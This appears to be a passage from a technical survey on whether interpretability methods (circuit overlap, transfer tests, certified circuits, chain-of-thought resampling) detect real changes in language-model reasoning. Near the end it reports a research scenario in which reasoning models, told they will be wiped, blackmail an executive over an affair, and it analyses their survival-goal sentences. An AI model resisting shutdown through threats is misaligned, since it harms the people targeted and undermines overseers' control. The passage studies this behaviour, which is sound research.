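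One attention head in GPT-2 small moved the correct name to the output under both name orders but received different information in each. Other components marked the correct name as the second item in a pair when it came second, while the head relied on more general cues about sentence structure when it came first. A language model generated these descriptions, so Franco and colleagues consider them only suggestive. Their method ranks candidates by integrated gradients, so it is not fully independent of the EAP family, but it shares fewer weaknesses with CEAP than EAP-IG does.

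A change in the circuit reflects a change in the model's internal mechanism only if the explainer is right about which connections matter. Even then, two different sets of connections could perform the same function. Checking for this requires a transfer test, which measures whether a circuit found on one task variant also works on another. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that circuits transferred in both directions for 43 of 136 pairs of task variants.

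Wu and colleagues also tested whether sparse models, in which most weights are zero, use one circuit for all templates, and found little sign that they do. On a task about closing quotation marks in computer code, the average overlap between templates was 0.31 for a sparse model and 0.37 for the ordinary model closest to it in performance. Making the sparse models sparser raised the overlap between templates, but also between unrelated tasks, so the models may simply have been reusing the few connections they had.

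### Scores for single inputs: an artefact of the measure

A circuit that reproduces the model's behaviour well on average can have terrible scores on individual inputs. Wu and colleagues grade circuits by unfaithfulness:

$$U=\left|1-\frac{Q_{\text{circuit}}}{Q_{\text{model}}}\right|$$

Each Q is the change in the measure from the corrupted to the clean input. A perfect score is 0. For one sentence, U was 0.267 with 31 connections but rose to around 80 as the circuit grew.

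Such extreme values usually come from dividing by a number close to zero. Suppose the full model's measure changes by 0.50 on one sentence and the circuit's by 0.45. The gap is 0.05 and U is 0.1. On another sentence, the model's measure changes by 0.01 and the circuit's by 0.03. The gap is only 0.02, but U is 2. Throughout their tests, Wu and colleagues found that inputs with a small change in the model tended to have worse unfaithfulness but smaller absolute gaps.

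They also found that when the total effect is larger, the most important connections gain much more than the minor ones. When the total effect is small, the minor connections therefore make up a larger share of it, and a circuit that leaves them out scores worse. The ranking of the connections stays similar within a template, so the effects vary in size without clear evidence of a new mechanism. Wu and colleagues recommend adding up the changes over all inputs before dividing, so that a few tiny denominators do not dominate the result.

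### Why the results on paraphrases differ

The studies that found overlaps of 0.80 and almost zero compared different things, so their results need not conflict. A third study, *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026), helps connect them. It used a version of EAP that tracks word positions to examine language models that rate texts. The researchers reworded the instructions and, in a second test, also renamed labels such as "Premise" and "Hypothesis".

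| Study | Models and task | Circuit describes | Change | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Méloux and colleagues | GPT-2 small and Llama, two tasks | A dataset | Paraphrase | 0.64 to 0.89 |
| Feldhus and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B, rating texts | A dataset | Reworded instruction | 0.54 to 0.75 |
| Feldhus and colleagues | The same | A dataset | Reworded instruction and new labels | 0.42 to 0.56 |
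| Wu and colleagues | GPT-2 small, verb agreement | One sentence | Template from the other group | Almost 0 |

Averaging over a dataset can hide a switch between circuits. Suppose that 60% of prompts use one set of 100 connections, the other 40% use a separate set of 100, and every connection has an effect of 1 when the model uses it. The connections in the two sets then have average scores of 0.6 and 0.4. A circuit of 200 connections includes both sets in almost every sample, so it looks stable even though each prompt uses only half of it.

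Averaging can also exaggerate a change. If the circuit is limited to 100 connections, it contains only the first set. If the proportions in the dataset are then reversed, it contains only the second, and the overlap falls from 1 to 0 even though the model processes each prompt as before. A circuit for a dataset can therefore be weak evidence of whether an edit changed the computation on a particular input.

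The tasks also explain part of the difference. Wu and colleagues' most striking result is for verb agreement, the one task that Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase. With their single, simple type of prompt, GPT-2 small had an overlap of 1.00 on this task under resampling. This is consistent with a circuit that is stable within a template. However, the figure is a little suspicious, because the study reports no difference between the circuit's output probabilities and the model's, even though their answers differed on 6% to 8% of inputs.

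Feldhus and colleagues come closest to the needed comparison, because they also measured the overlap between circuits from two random halves of the same data. Rewording the instruction changed the circuit about as much as switching to the other half. Because the original and reworded prompts share the same examples, unlike the two halves, their circuits should have been nearly identical if wording had no effect. Rewording therefore changed the scores by an amount similar to ordinary sampling error, although Feldhus and colleagues take the result as evidence that the circuits are robust to wording.

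### Circuits with a stability guarantee

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) deals with unstable circuits by keeping only the components that survive repeated sampling. The procedure deletes each example from the dataset with probability p, runs a circuit-discovery method on the rest, and repeats this 1,000 times. A component enters the certified circuit if a statistical test shows that the method includes it in more than a share τ of runs, such as 95%. If the method consistently excludes the component, the procedure certifies that it is outside the circuit. Otherwise, the procedure abstains and leaves the component out of the certified circuit.

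The guarantee covers any set of up to r additions, deletions or replacements in the dataset. To see why it works, suppose someone replaces r examples. A run is unaffected if it would have deleted all of them anyway, which has probability pʳ. The component's share of the runs can therefore fall by at most 1 − pʳ, and it keeps its majority if

$$\tau-(1-p^{\,r})\ge 0.5\quad\Longrightarrow\quad r=\left\lfloor\frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p}\right\rfloor$$

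With τ = 0.95, r is 1 when p = 0.6 and 59 when p = 0.99. The proof guarantees only that the majority stays on the same side. A component's share could still fall from 95% to 60%, and the procedure would then abstain on that component if rerun.

The large guarantees also require deleting almost all of the data. For language tasks, Anani and colleagues used 100 prompts and values of p up to 0.99. At 0.99, an average of one prompt remains per run and about 37% of runs would have none, so the result depends on what the discovery method returns for an empty dataset. Still, the certified circuits for GPT-2 small matched the accuracy of ordinary EAP-IG circuits on the three tasks with 38% to 75% fewer connections.

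The procedure gets this stability by leaving out whatever varies. If half of the prompts use one route through the network and half use another, each route appears in only about half of the one-prompt runs, and the procedure abstains on both. A certified circuit could therefore omit the components that would reveal a real change in the model's reasoning. The guarantee also covers only edits to the dataset, so it does not apply when a word in the single prompt being explained is replaced with a synonym.

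A more accurate circuit also isn't necessarily more faithful to the network. On photographs chosen to fool image classifiers, the certified circuits for the network ResNet-101 were 94% accurate, while the full network was 7% accurate. But Anani and colleagues tested each circuit only on images of its own class, so a crocodile circuit that answered "crocodile" for every image would get a perfect score. They see the improvement as a sign that certification removes misleading features. If the full network relies on those features, however, an explanation of its errors has to include them. Anani and colleagues also warn against treating certified circuits as complete accounts of a model.

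A stable circuit also isn't necessarily the only correct one. If a network contains two copies of the same calculation and either is enough to produce the answer, one discovery method might always select the first copy and another the second. Both circuits could be certified and reproduce the model's behaviour without sharing a single connection. Feldhus and colleagues saw a milder form of this when they scored the same models on the same data with two related methods. The resulting circuits overlapped by only 0.41 to 0.43 on average, far above chance but well short of full agreement.

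## Testing whether different circuits do different work

Low overlap between the circuits for an original and an edited input does not show that the model reasoned differently. If the network has several routes to the answer, the edit may only have changed which one the discovery method found. Researchers can check this by running each circuit on the other kind of input, or by moving internal values from one run of the model into another.

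### Transfer tests and interchange interventions

A copying task makes both methods easy to follow. The model reads A B C D, then some unrelated words, then A B C again, and should predict D. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) uses prompts made of five words, the target, ten unrelated words, and the same five words again. A corrupted version replaces the second set of five with random words, so the model has nothing to match.

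Suppose a method finds one circuit on prompts made of rare words and another on prompts made of common words. A transfer test of the rare-word circuit works as follows:

1. Give the model a common-word prompt.
2. Let only the rare-word circuit respond to it, and hold every other connection at its value on the corrupted prompt.
3. Compare the result with that of the common-word circuit on the same prompt.

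If both circuits predict D about equally often, the rare-word circuit transfers. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* measures the shortfall as

$$\Delta_{i\to j}=f(C_j,D_j)-f(C_i,D_j)$$

where C_i is the circuit found on inputs of kind i, D_j is a set of test inputs of kind j, and f measures how well a circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour. A transfer counts as failed only if the shortfall exceeds the variation expected from resampling the test inputs.

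An interchange intervention is activation patching between two prompts with different answers. Suppose the answer is "thistle" in the rare-word prompt and "house" in the common-word prompt. The experimenter takes the model's internal state in some layer at the last word of the rare-word prompt and patches it into the run on the common-word prompt. If the model now predicts "thistle", the later layers can use the state no matter which kind of prompt it came from. Interchange accuracy is the share of patches that make the model predict the answer from the other prompt.

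### Circuits for rare and common words

Replacing a word with a synonym usually changes how common the word is, so it helps to know whether word frequency alone affects a model's computation. Bayat Makou and colleagues studied five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They counted how often each word occurs in the models' training text and grouped the words into four frequency bands matched for word length. For a control condition, they drew words from all four bands in proportion to their frequency. They sampled new words and ran ACDC three times for each model and condition, which gave 75 circuits.

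| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy, own condition | Accuracy, other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 42% | 39% |
| 160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 92% | 90% |
| 410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% | 95% |
| 1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 93% | 90% |
| 1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 88% | 86% |

Frequency affected which connections ACDC kept, since circuits from different bands overlapped slightly less than circuits from the same band. But most of the variation was between repeated draws from a single band. In the largest model, pairs of circuits from the same band overlapped by only 0.385 on average, yet each circuit was about as accurate on the other's test prompts as on its own. Across the five models, the ratio of the two accuracies was between 0.990 and 1.017.

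Many connections seem interchangeable. In the largest model, the connections shared by all five conditions kept only 14% of the full circuits' accuracy. The connections that appeared in at least three conditions kept at least 99% in every model with more than 70 million parameters.

Bayat Makou and colleagues also report a transfer efficiency of 81% to 97% for band-specific connections. They add these connections to the core that all five conditions share, then divide the average gain in accuracy on the other conditions by the gain on the original one. They define band-specific connections as those found in only one condition, but they appear to have added every connection outside the core. In all five models, the gain on the original condition equals the whole gap between the core and the full circuit (0.756 in the largest model), whereas they report that connections found in only one condition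 add almost nothing. If they did add every connection outside the core, the transfer efficiency repeats the comparison of whole circuits in the table and is not separate evidence about band-specific connections.

Accuracy also depended on the direction of transfer, which the averages don't show. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, circuits from the two lower bands were 92.1% accurate on prompts from the two higher bands, but circuits from the higher bands were only 71.7% accurate on prompts from the lower ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to size, since the circuits for rarer words are larger and contain most of the connections in the others. Rare-word prompts may also be harder for any pruned circuit. Or rare words may need some connections that common words do not, which would be a real change in the model's reasoning.

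The interchange results are weaker evidence than their high accuracy suggests. In the four larger models, interchange accuracy was at least 0.94, and accuracy for swaps between bands was within 0.004 of accuracy for swaps within a band. But these figures come from the layer where the swap worked best, which was layer 23 of 24 in the 410-million-parameter model. By then the state at the last word largely contains the answer, so swapping it should transfer the answer regardless of how the model found it. A more demanding test would swap an earlier value, such as the information about where the first A B C occurred. That would require prompts that vary the target's position, which is always the sixth word here.

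Bayat Makou and colleagues did find one real difference between the frequency bands. They read off the model's best guess after each layer and found that it settled on the final prediction later for low-frequency words (78% to 90% of the way through the network) than for high-frequency words (61% to 72%). The model can therefore apply the same copying rule to both but carry it out differently.

### Whether these tests could have found a change

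Failing to find different computations means little unless the tests can detect them. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained small transformers on a task with two rules, where the first word of the prompt is a cue that determines which rule applies. Under one rule, the model must copy a word from the prompt. Under the other, it must ignore the prompt and recall an answer from a table it memorised during training.

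Seven of the ten transformers learned both rules. The researchers then removed groups of components to check that the rules used different parts of the network. In six of the seven, removing attention heads damaged copying but not recall, while removing the blocks that separately process each word position damaged recall but not copying. They ran the same circuit analysis on these six.

| | Same rule, different draws | Different rules |
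|---|---|---|
| Average overlap | 0.789 | 0.211 |
| Performance after transfer | 99.9% of original accuracy | 57.7% accuracy |

Guessing would give 50%, because each test compared the correct answer with the other rule's answer. The transfer test therefore clearly detected the change of rule. But this was an easy case, with one rule in the attention heads and the other mostly outside them, and it does not show that the test would distinguish two ways of copying. The cue also changes both the rule and the correct answer. If the prompt and the memorised table gave the same answer, changing the cue would switch the rule without changing the output, which is the case that matters for unstable explanations.

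For the copying task, the test had an 80% chance of detecting a circuit's accuracy advantage on its own band only if the advantage was at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. The measured advantages were 1.6 to 2.9 points and statistically reliable in all five models. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute them to the use of values from corrupted prompts, because the advantage disappeared when they set the excluded connections to zero. But zeroing also reduced the accuracy of the three largest models almost to nothing, which left little to measure. When they used average values instead, transfer efficiency in the largest model fell to 66%. The difference was not statistically significant, but with only 15 circuits per model, this is weak evidence of no difference.

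A smaller replication tested verb agreement, with each model choosing between "is" and "are" when the noun nearest the verb differed in number from the subject. Transfer efficiency across three matched frequency bands was 94% to 99%, and the own-band advantage was reliable in only one of the five models. However, circuits from different bands overlapped about as much as circuits from the same band, so there was hardly any structural difference to explain. The replication also omitted the interchange interventions.

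The way researchers run a circuit also affects the result. A more lenient method keeps every outgoing connection of any component that contributes at least one connection to the circuit. In the largest model, this raised the accuracy of the core shared by all five conditions from 12% to about 97%. With this method, almost any circuit would seem to transfer.

The study leaves two finer levels untested. ACDC keeps or drops a connection for all word positions at once, so it would not detect two bands using the same connection at different positions. The circuits also do not show what information passes along a connection or which features inside a component carry it.

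### Prompts with a different structure

In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) studied what happens to GPT-2 small's circuit for indirect object identification when the sentence changes. According to the original account, the circuit finds the names in the prompt, suppresses the one that appears twice and outputs the other. That method should fail if "Mary was happy" is inserted so that both names appear twice, but the model still preferred the correct name about 89% of the time.

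Nainani and colleagues then found new circuits for the longer prompts. With two mentions of the correct name, the circuit reused all 26 components and 110 connections of the original and added ten more connections. With three mentions, it added 20. The model therefore seems to have extended the old mechanism instead of replacing it.

The old circuit did better on the new prompts than the full model. With three mentions of the correct name, the scores for the two names differed by 1.23 in the model and 3.17 in the circuit. The test had made the task easier by blocking every path to the heads that detect repeated names except the one from the second mention of the wrong name. That remaining path carried the information about which name to suppress. A transfer test should therefore compare a circuit with the full model as well as count correct answers. This matters less for the copying task,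 where the larger models were at least 92.9% accurate, so a circuit could not do much better.

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery* provides the broadest set of transfer tests, covering four tasks with variants that differ in complexity, sentence structure or subject matter. Circuits transferred in both directions for 43 pairs of variants, in only one direction for 86, and in neither direction for seven. One-way transfer is ambiguous because one mechanism may contain the other or the two may partly overlap.

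Circuits transferred in both directions between all nine pairs of variants of a copying task, across three models of up to 8 billion parameters. This agrees with Bayat Makou and colleagues' findings. Tasks that require more than copying gave different results. When Qwen2.5-7B had to remember which object was in which box, the circuit for questions about the first object scored 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth object.

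Overlap predicted these outcomes poorly. The median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both directions, 0.55 for those that transferred in one, and 0.45 for those that transferred in neither.

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* also shows that a circuit can transfer between tasks that rely on different mechanisms. A circuit found on an equal mixture of arithmetic and box prompts scored 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on boxes. The circuit for arithmetic alone scored −0.17 on boxes, worse than no circuit at all. The mixed circuit worked on both tasks because it contained parts of both mechanisms. A successful transfer therefore shows that the circuit contains enough to do the new task, but the model may use different parts of it for different prompts.

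### The same component with different signals

Franco and colleagues look at the information that reaches an attention head. A head gives each pair of words a score that determines how strongly one word draws information from the other. They split this score into channels:

$$A'_{ds}=\sum_k (x_d\cdot u_k)\,\sigma_k\,(v_k\cdot x_s)$$

Here x_d is the model's internal state at the word that receives information, and x_s is its state at the word that supplies it. The vectors u_k and v_k and the number σ_k come from the head's weights. A signal is what one earlier component writes into one channel. To find the signals that matter, Franco and colleagues rank them by contribution and remove them one at a time until the head's attention to the supplying word falls below a threshold.

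Under this measure, two circuits overlap only where the same components communicate through the same channel. Circuits with identical components could therefore have zero overlap, so the measure is much more sensitive to differences than the overlap of ordinary connections.

In GPT-2 small, the signals that reached the name-copying head under the two name orders had a negative cosine similarity, so they pointed in partly opposite directions. Four heads wrote the "second item in a pair" mark, which the model relied on only when the correct name came second. Another head wrote the same mark at the end of the prompt, and the match made the name-copying head attend to that name.

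In a multilingual model, the circuits for English, Spanish, French and Portuguese prompts also used many of the same components, but some of the signals depended on the language. Comparing components could therefore miss a change that comparing signals would detect.

Franco and colleagues interpret the different signals as distinct mechanisms. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite the same result as an example of a component that keeps its role while its signals differ, and compare it to circuits that perform the same function through different connections. Both interpretations can be correct at different levels, because the head still copies a name but the model has found that name in a different way. How the model found the name seems more important for deciding whether its reasoning changed. Removing the signals measurably affected performance, so they contribute to it. But Franco and colleagues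 do not report moving signals between the two name orders, so it is unclear whether one set could replace the other.

### The same answer after a reworded instruction

In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) tested five ways of asking Llama-3.2-3B, a 28-layer language model, to count the word "apple" in a list of ten. To see which number scored highest partway through, Venkatesh applied the model's final output step to its internal state before and after layer 26.

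| Phrasing | Before layer 26 | After layer 26 | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 14 | 14 |
| "How many" | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| List first | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| "Tally" | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| Simple | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The model gave the correct answer, 10, to both the "how many" and "tally" versions. But it already favoured 10 before layer 26 in the "how many" version, while in the "tally" version it switched from 8 to 10 only after that layer. This suggests that paraphrases can produce the same output but different internal states late in the network.

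The evidence is limited to one prompt for each phrasing, and if 8 and 10 were nearly tied, a tiny difference could have changed which ranked first. The leading number also doesn't fully describe the model's state. The original and "how many" versions both had 10 in the lead before layer 26 but ended with different answers, so the layer must have responded to something other than the leading number.

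Internal states can also agree when the model's reasoning differs. Venkatesh could read the correct count from Llama's state at the last word with a simple linear model, even when Llama wrongly answered 14. The states for two prompts may therefore contain the same correct information while the model uses it for only one of them.

### What would settle the disagreement

These studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because they changed different things and compared the model at different levels.

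| Study | What changed | Transfer test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayat Makou and colleagues | Word frequency | Yes | Mostly the same work |
| Nainani and colleagues | Extra mentions of a name | Yes | Same components, more connections |
| *Data-driven Circuit Discovery* | Complexity, structure or subject | Yes | Often transferred in only one direction |
| Franco and colleagues | Name order or wording | No | Different signals |
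| Venkatesh | Instruction | No | Different late states |

Word frequency does not change what the copying task requires, so there is little reason to expect the model to use another rule. Changing the order of two names makes a new shortcut available, such as choosing the second name in a pair. The copying results don't show that sentence structure has no effect, and the name results don't show that every synonym changes the mechanism. The evidence for a real change is currently better for sentence structure than for word frequency, mainly because some circuits failed to transfer in either direction.

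For word frequency, the next step is to find circuits that treat each word position separately and test whether they transfer between rare and common words. If they work equally well on both, a hidden change in position becomes unlikely. Bayat Makou and colleagues used three draws per frequency band but recommend at least five for models with a billion or more parameters.

The name-order result allows a sharper test. An experimenter could take the signal that reaches the copying head at the final word when the correct name comes second, and insert it into a prompt where the correct name comes first. If the signal means "choose the second item", the head should choose the wrong name, which would confirm a change in the model's reasoning. If it only means "choose the name that was not repeated", the head should still choose correctly, which would suggest that the different signals have the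 same function.

Wu and colleagues found that GPT-2 small uses nearly separate circuits for two groups of verb-agreement templates. This finding needs a test that runs each group's circuit on the other group's templates. If both circuits fail, but circuits found from repeated samples of the same template still work on each other's samples, that would support a change of mechanism.

For the counting task, the experimenter could replace what the layers after layer 26 add in the "tally" version with what they add in the "how many" version. If "tally" depends on a late correction, its answer should go back to 8. Moving the whole state between the two versions would be uninformative, because both already lead to 10. The test should use many words and list lengths, to rule out the possibility that a near-tie in a single prompt explains the result.

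### Proving that one circuit works for every small edit

All of these tests use a limited sample of inputs, so a circuit could still fail on an edit that nobody tried. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use mathematical verification to cover every input within a given distance of the original. For an image classifier, they require

$$|f_C(z)-f_G(z)|\le\delta\quad\text{for every } z \text{ with } \|z-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon$$

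where f_G(z) is the full network's score for the correct class and f_C(z) is the circuit's score with all other components set to zero. The limit ε applies to the change in each pixel, and δ is the largest difference allowed between the two scores.

To check this, they join the network and a copy of the circuit so that both receive the same input. A verification program then calculates limits on the difference between their outputs over the whole region. If the limits are too loose to give an answer, it divides the problem into smaller parts. The search for a circuit starts with the full network and drops a component only if the guarantee still holds without it.

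Hadad and colleagues compared these certified circuits with ordinary ones, found by checking only a few sample images. The ordinary circuits stayed within the allowed difference over the whole region in only 9.5% to 46.5% of cases, depending on the dataset. The certified circuits always did, and they were slightly larger. For a network that recognises handwritten digits, the certified circuits averaged 15.8 neurons and the ordinary ones 12.6. But finding a certified circuit took about ten minutes, while finding an ordinary one took a third of a second.

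If the original and edited images both lie in the certified region, the same small set of components is enough to reproduce the network's score for both. This is a stronger result than a successful transfer on test images, but it does not prove that the components work the same way on both images, because different parts of the circuit could become active. Certification is more informative when the circuit is small, since the full network would pass the test as its own circuit whatever changed inside it.

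The guarantee also leaves open which circuit the network relies on. Hadad and colleagues give an example with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, that can each be 0 or 1. The network combines six components with XOR, an operation that gives 1 when exactly one of two values is 1, and its output always equals x₂. One component that simply passes on x₂ is a perfect circuit. So is a pair of other components that compute x₁ and x₁ XOR x₂, because combining them removes x₁:

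$$x_1\oplus(x_1\oplus x_2)=x_2$$

These circuits share no components and agree with the network on every possible input, but they reach the answer in different ways.

The method currently works only on small networks. Hadad and colleagues tested four image models, with 8 to 72 neurons or filters to choose from. The digit network has 10,479 parameters, and the largest network has about 270,000, judging by its layer sizes. By comparison, GPT-2 small has 124 million parameters.

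Text also does not vary continuously as pixel values do. A region around a word's embedding large enough to include a synonym would also include many points that correspond to no word, and a circuit might fail the test only at those points. For a fixed list of synonyms, researchers can check every combination without a verifier. With ten alternatives for each of three words, a sentence has 1,331 versions, including the original, which is few enough to run them all through GPT-2 small and a candidate circuit.

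## Chains of thought: separating sampling noise from the effect of an edit

The circuit experiments compared predictions that a model repeats exactly when it runs without randomness. But a model usually samples its chains of thought at random, so two from the same prompt usually differ. Any difference, whatever its cause, affects the steps that follow, because the model generates each token (a word or piece of a word) based on the text so far.

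### A report and a working part

*State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) compares a language model to a person who must solve a problem on a whiteboard but loses all memory every ten seconds. In each interval, the person can read the board and add one word. The board is essential because nothing else lasts from one interval to the next. But an observer could easily misread it, since the person may do several calculations mentally and write down only the result, or write in a private code.

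A program that computes the Catalan numbers, a sequence from counting problems, shows the same thing. It calculates each number from the earlier ones and adds it to a list: 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. The program needs the list to reach 42, but the list does not contain the formula. Another program could write 11, 11, 12, 15, 24 and subtract 10 from each number before using it. That list would work equally well, but a reader who assumed the program used the numbers as written would be wrong.

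A chain of thought can therefore be judged separately on how well it describes the way the model reached its answer and on whether a different text would have led to a different answer. The Catalan list strongly affects the answer but is a poor description of how the model reached it.

Levy and colleagues argue that changing the text leads to a different process. This is literally true, but by that standard two runs on the same unedited prompt are also different processes. To say that an edit changed the model's reasoning, an experimenter has to show that it changed the distribution of texts, meaning how often the model writes each kind of reasoning.

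### One text before and one text after

Suppose that a model recommends a loan, and that its chain of thought cites the applicant's steady income in 62 of 100 runs. After a small edit to the prompt, it cites steady income in 48 of 100. If these are the true rates, two single runs of the original prompt differ on this point with probability

$$2\times 0.62\times 0.38\approx 0.47$$

With one run of the original prompt and one of the edited prompt, the probability that the reason appears in only one of the two texts is 0.62 × 0.52 + 0.38 × 0.48, or about 0.50. Such a difference is almost as likely if the edit has no effect. Someone who thought the edit had an even chance of having this effect should therefore raise that chance only from 50% to about 52% after seeing the difference.

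The full sets of runs are more informative. With a pooled rate of 0.55,

$$z=\frac{0.62-0.48}{\sqrt{0.55\times 0.45\times\left(\frac{1}{100}+\frac{1}{100}\right)}}\approx 2.0$$

A gap this large would arise by chance about 5% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from almost zero to 28 percentage points, so the size of the effect is still very uncertain after 200 runs. If the true difference is 14 points, an experiment of this size would detect it only about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take nearly 200 runs per prompt. An experimenter who checks 20 reasons should expect about one to pass the 5% threshold by chance.

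### Grouping texts by meaning

To count reasons, someone must first decide which ones to look for. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, compare whole texts instead. They sample the same number of outputs from each prompt and convert each output into an embedding meant to represent its meaning. They then compare two sets of similarity scores, one between pairs of original outputs and one between original and edited outputs. To test whether the two sets differ by more than chance, they shuffle the outputs between the prompts many times and repeat the calculation. This permutation test needs no further runs of the model.

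A negative result means only that the chosen similarity measure detected no difference. The result also depends on which pairs of texts are compared. Suppose the original prompt produces two kinds of reasoning equally often, and the edited prompt produces only the first kind. Two texts from the original prompt match half the time, and so do a text from the original prompt and one from the edited prompt. The two sets of scores look the same, although the edit eliminated one kind of reasoning. Comparing texts from the edited prompt with each other as well would reveal the change, because they always match.

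Similarly worded sentences can also have different effects. In one experiment described below, a model decided whether to interview job applicants. "So maybe he's too senior" lowered the chance of an interview by 2.7 percentage points for one résumé, while "So maybe he's overqualified" raised it by 1.0 to 1.3 points for four others. These estimates are small and noisy, but treating the two sentences as one reason would average effects that may be opposite.

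### Fixed seeds and greedy decoding

Using the same random seed for both prompts does not reliably remove the randomness from the comparison. The seed fixes the sequence of random numbers, but once the two texts differ in length or wording, the same number may select a noun in one and a verb in the other. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) note in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* that a shared seed is not enough when a model continues from a partly changed text, because the inputs contain different numbers of tokens.

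Their alternative gives every possible token its own random number at each step:

$$t_i=\arg\max_t\,\big(\log p_{i,t}+u_{i,t}\big)$$

Here p is the token's probability and u is random noise from a Gumbel distribution, which makes the model choose each token with exactly its usual probability. The experimenter stores the noise and reuses it after the edit, which removes many accidental differences. For example, if the model chose "A" when A had a probability of 0.6 and B had 0.4, it will choose "A" again when the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3.

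But Chatzi and colleagues also point out that other ways of generating the noise give the same probabilities, yet different answers about what the model would have written. In the loan example, the share of paired runs that differ could range from 14% to 90%, depending on how the noise links the two prompts. The model determines only the two rates, 62% and 48%. Shared noise can make an experiment more efficient, but it cannot establish what the model would have written in a particular run.

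Greedy decoding always picks the most probable next token. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) objects that this reduces a distribution of reasoning to one brittle text. Greedy decoding can also exaggerate or conceal the effect of an edit. Suppose a single token determines whether the text cites steady income, and an edit lowers the probability of citing it from 0.62 to 0.48. The greedy text would always cite steady income before the edit and never after it. A fall from 0.95 to 0.55 is almost three times as large, but the greedy text would still cite steady income.

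Greedy decoding is not reliably repeatable either. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines, 1,000 greedy runs of one prompt about Richard Feynman produced 80 different texts. All the runs were identical for the first 102 tokens, but then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The texts differed because servers process requests in batches, and the size of the batch changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which changes the rounding. With software that keeps the order fixed, all 1,000 texts were the same, though in a separate speed test this software took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26.

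The number format also affects greedy decoding. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, ran the same models on the same hardware in two common 16-bit formats, and between 49% and 100% of prompts gave different greedy texts, depending on the model and task. One small model gave different texts on 59 of 100 maths problems, and in 30 of those the two leading tokens were exactly tied at the point where the texts split. Another model's final answer changed between right and wrong on 19% of maths problems. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that a reasoning model's greedy texts could differ in length by up to 9,000 tokens across hardware settings. A greedy comparison of two prompts therefore needs a control for rounding. Even if greedy decoding were perfectly repeatable, the comparison would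 cover only one text per prompt.

### Resampling from a chosen sentence

Sampling from the start of a prompt shows how often the model writes a reason, but not whether the reason affects the answer. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) tests this by cutting a chain of thought at a chosen sentence and letting the model write the rest many times. If the answers change when the sentence is missing, the sentence affected them.

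Macar and colleagues' main scenario gives a model the role of an email assistant. The emails reveal that an executive named Kyle will wipe the assistant at 5 p.m. and that he is having an affair. Some models respond by threatening to expose the affair. The researchers collected 20 chains of thought from each of four reasoning models, all leading to blackmail, and generated 100 continuations for every sentence. Another language model sorted the final responses into six categories, from acceptance to explicit blackmail.

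Deleting a sentence once is a weak test, because the model may write the same idea again a few lines later. They therefore measure resilience as follows:

1. Cut the text at the sentence and generate a new continuation.
2. Find the new sentence closest in meaning to the original.
3. If it is close enough, cut the text there and repeat.
4. Count the rounds until the idea no longer returns.

To measure effect, they keep only the continuations in which the idea never returns and compare their outcomes with those of the original:

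$$\text{effect}(S_i)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A'\mid S_i\text{ never returns})\;\|\;p(A\mid S_i\text{ present})\,\big]$$

Here A and A′ are the outcomes with and without the sentence, and D_KL measures how much their distributions differ, with 0 meaning the distributions are identical.

Sentences such as "My primary goal is survival" were the least resilient, disappearing after about one to four rounds. Their effect was about 0.001 to 0.003. If blackmail occurred half the time, that would be a shift of two to four percentage points, which is too small to distinguish from zero with 100 runs. Sentences that set out a plan had the largest effects. Under the simpler measure, which allows the idea to return, all types of sentence had roughly equal importance.

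The method partly guarantees the result for plans, because a continuation that never again mentions threatening Kyle is unlikely to end in a threat to him, whatever made the model drop the idea. The result for self-preservation is more informative, because models that stopped mentioning survival could still send the threat, and they did. It shows that the sentences about survival had little effect, although the goal could have influenced the model without appearing in the text. Macar and colleagues likewise do not treat the result as proof that self-preservation plays no role.

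The method also depends on what counts as the same idea. The threshold is the median similarity, so about half of the replacement sentences count as different even if all of them are paraphrases. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* notes that the estimates also become noisy when a model nearly always writes the same thing, because very few different sentences remain.

### Why hand-written edits had little effect

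Researchers often test a chain of thought by inserting a sentence of their own. Macar and colleagues compared such insertions with sentences the model might have written at that point. To find these sentences, they sampled many possible next sentences and kept those with the intended meaning, such as doubt or an ethical concern. The insertions they compared them with were written by hand, taken from a different model, or taken from the same model in a different context.

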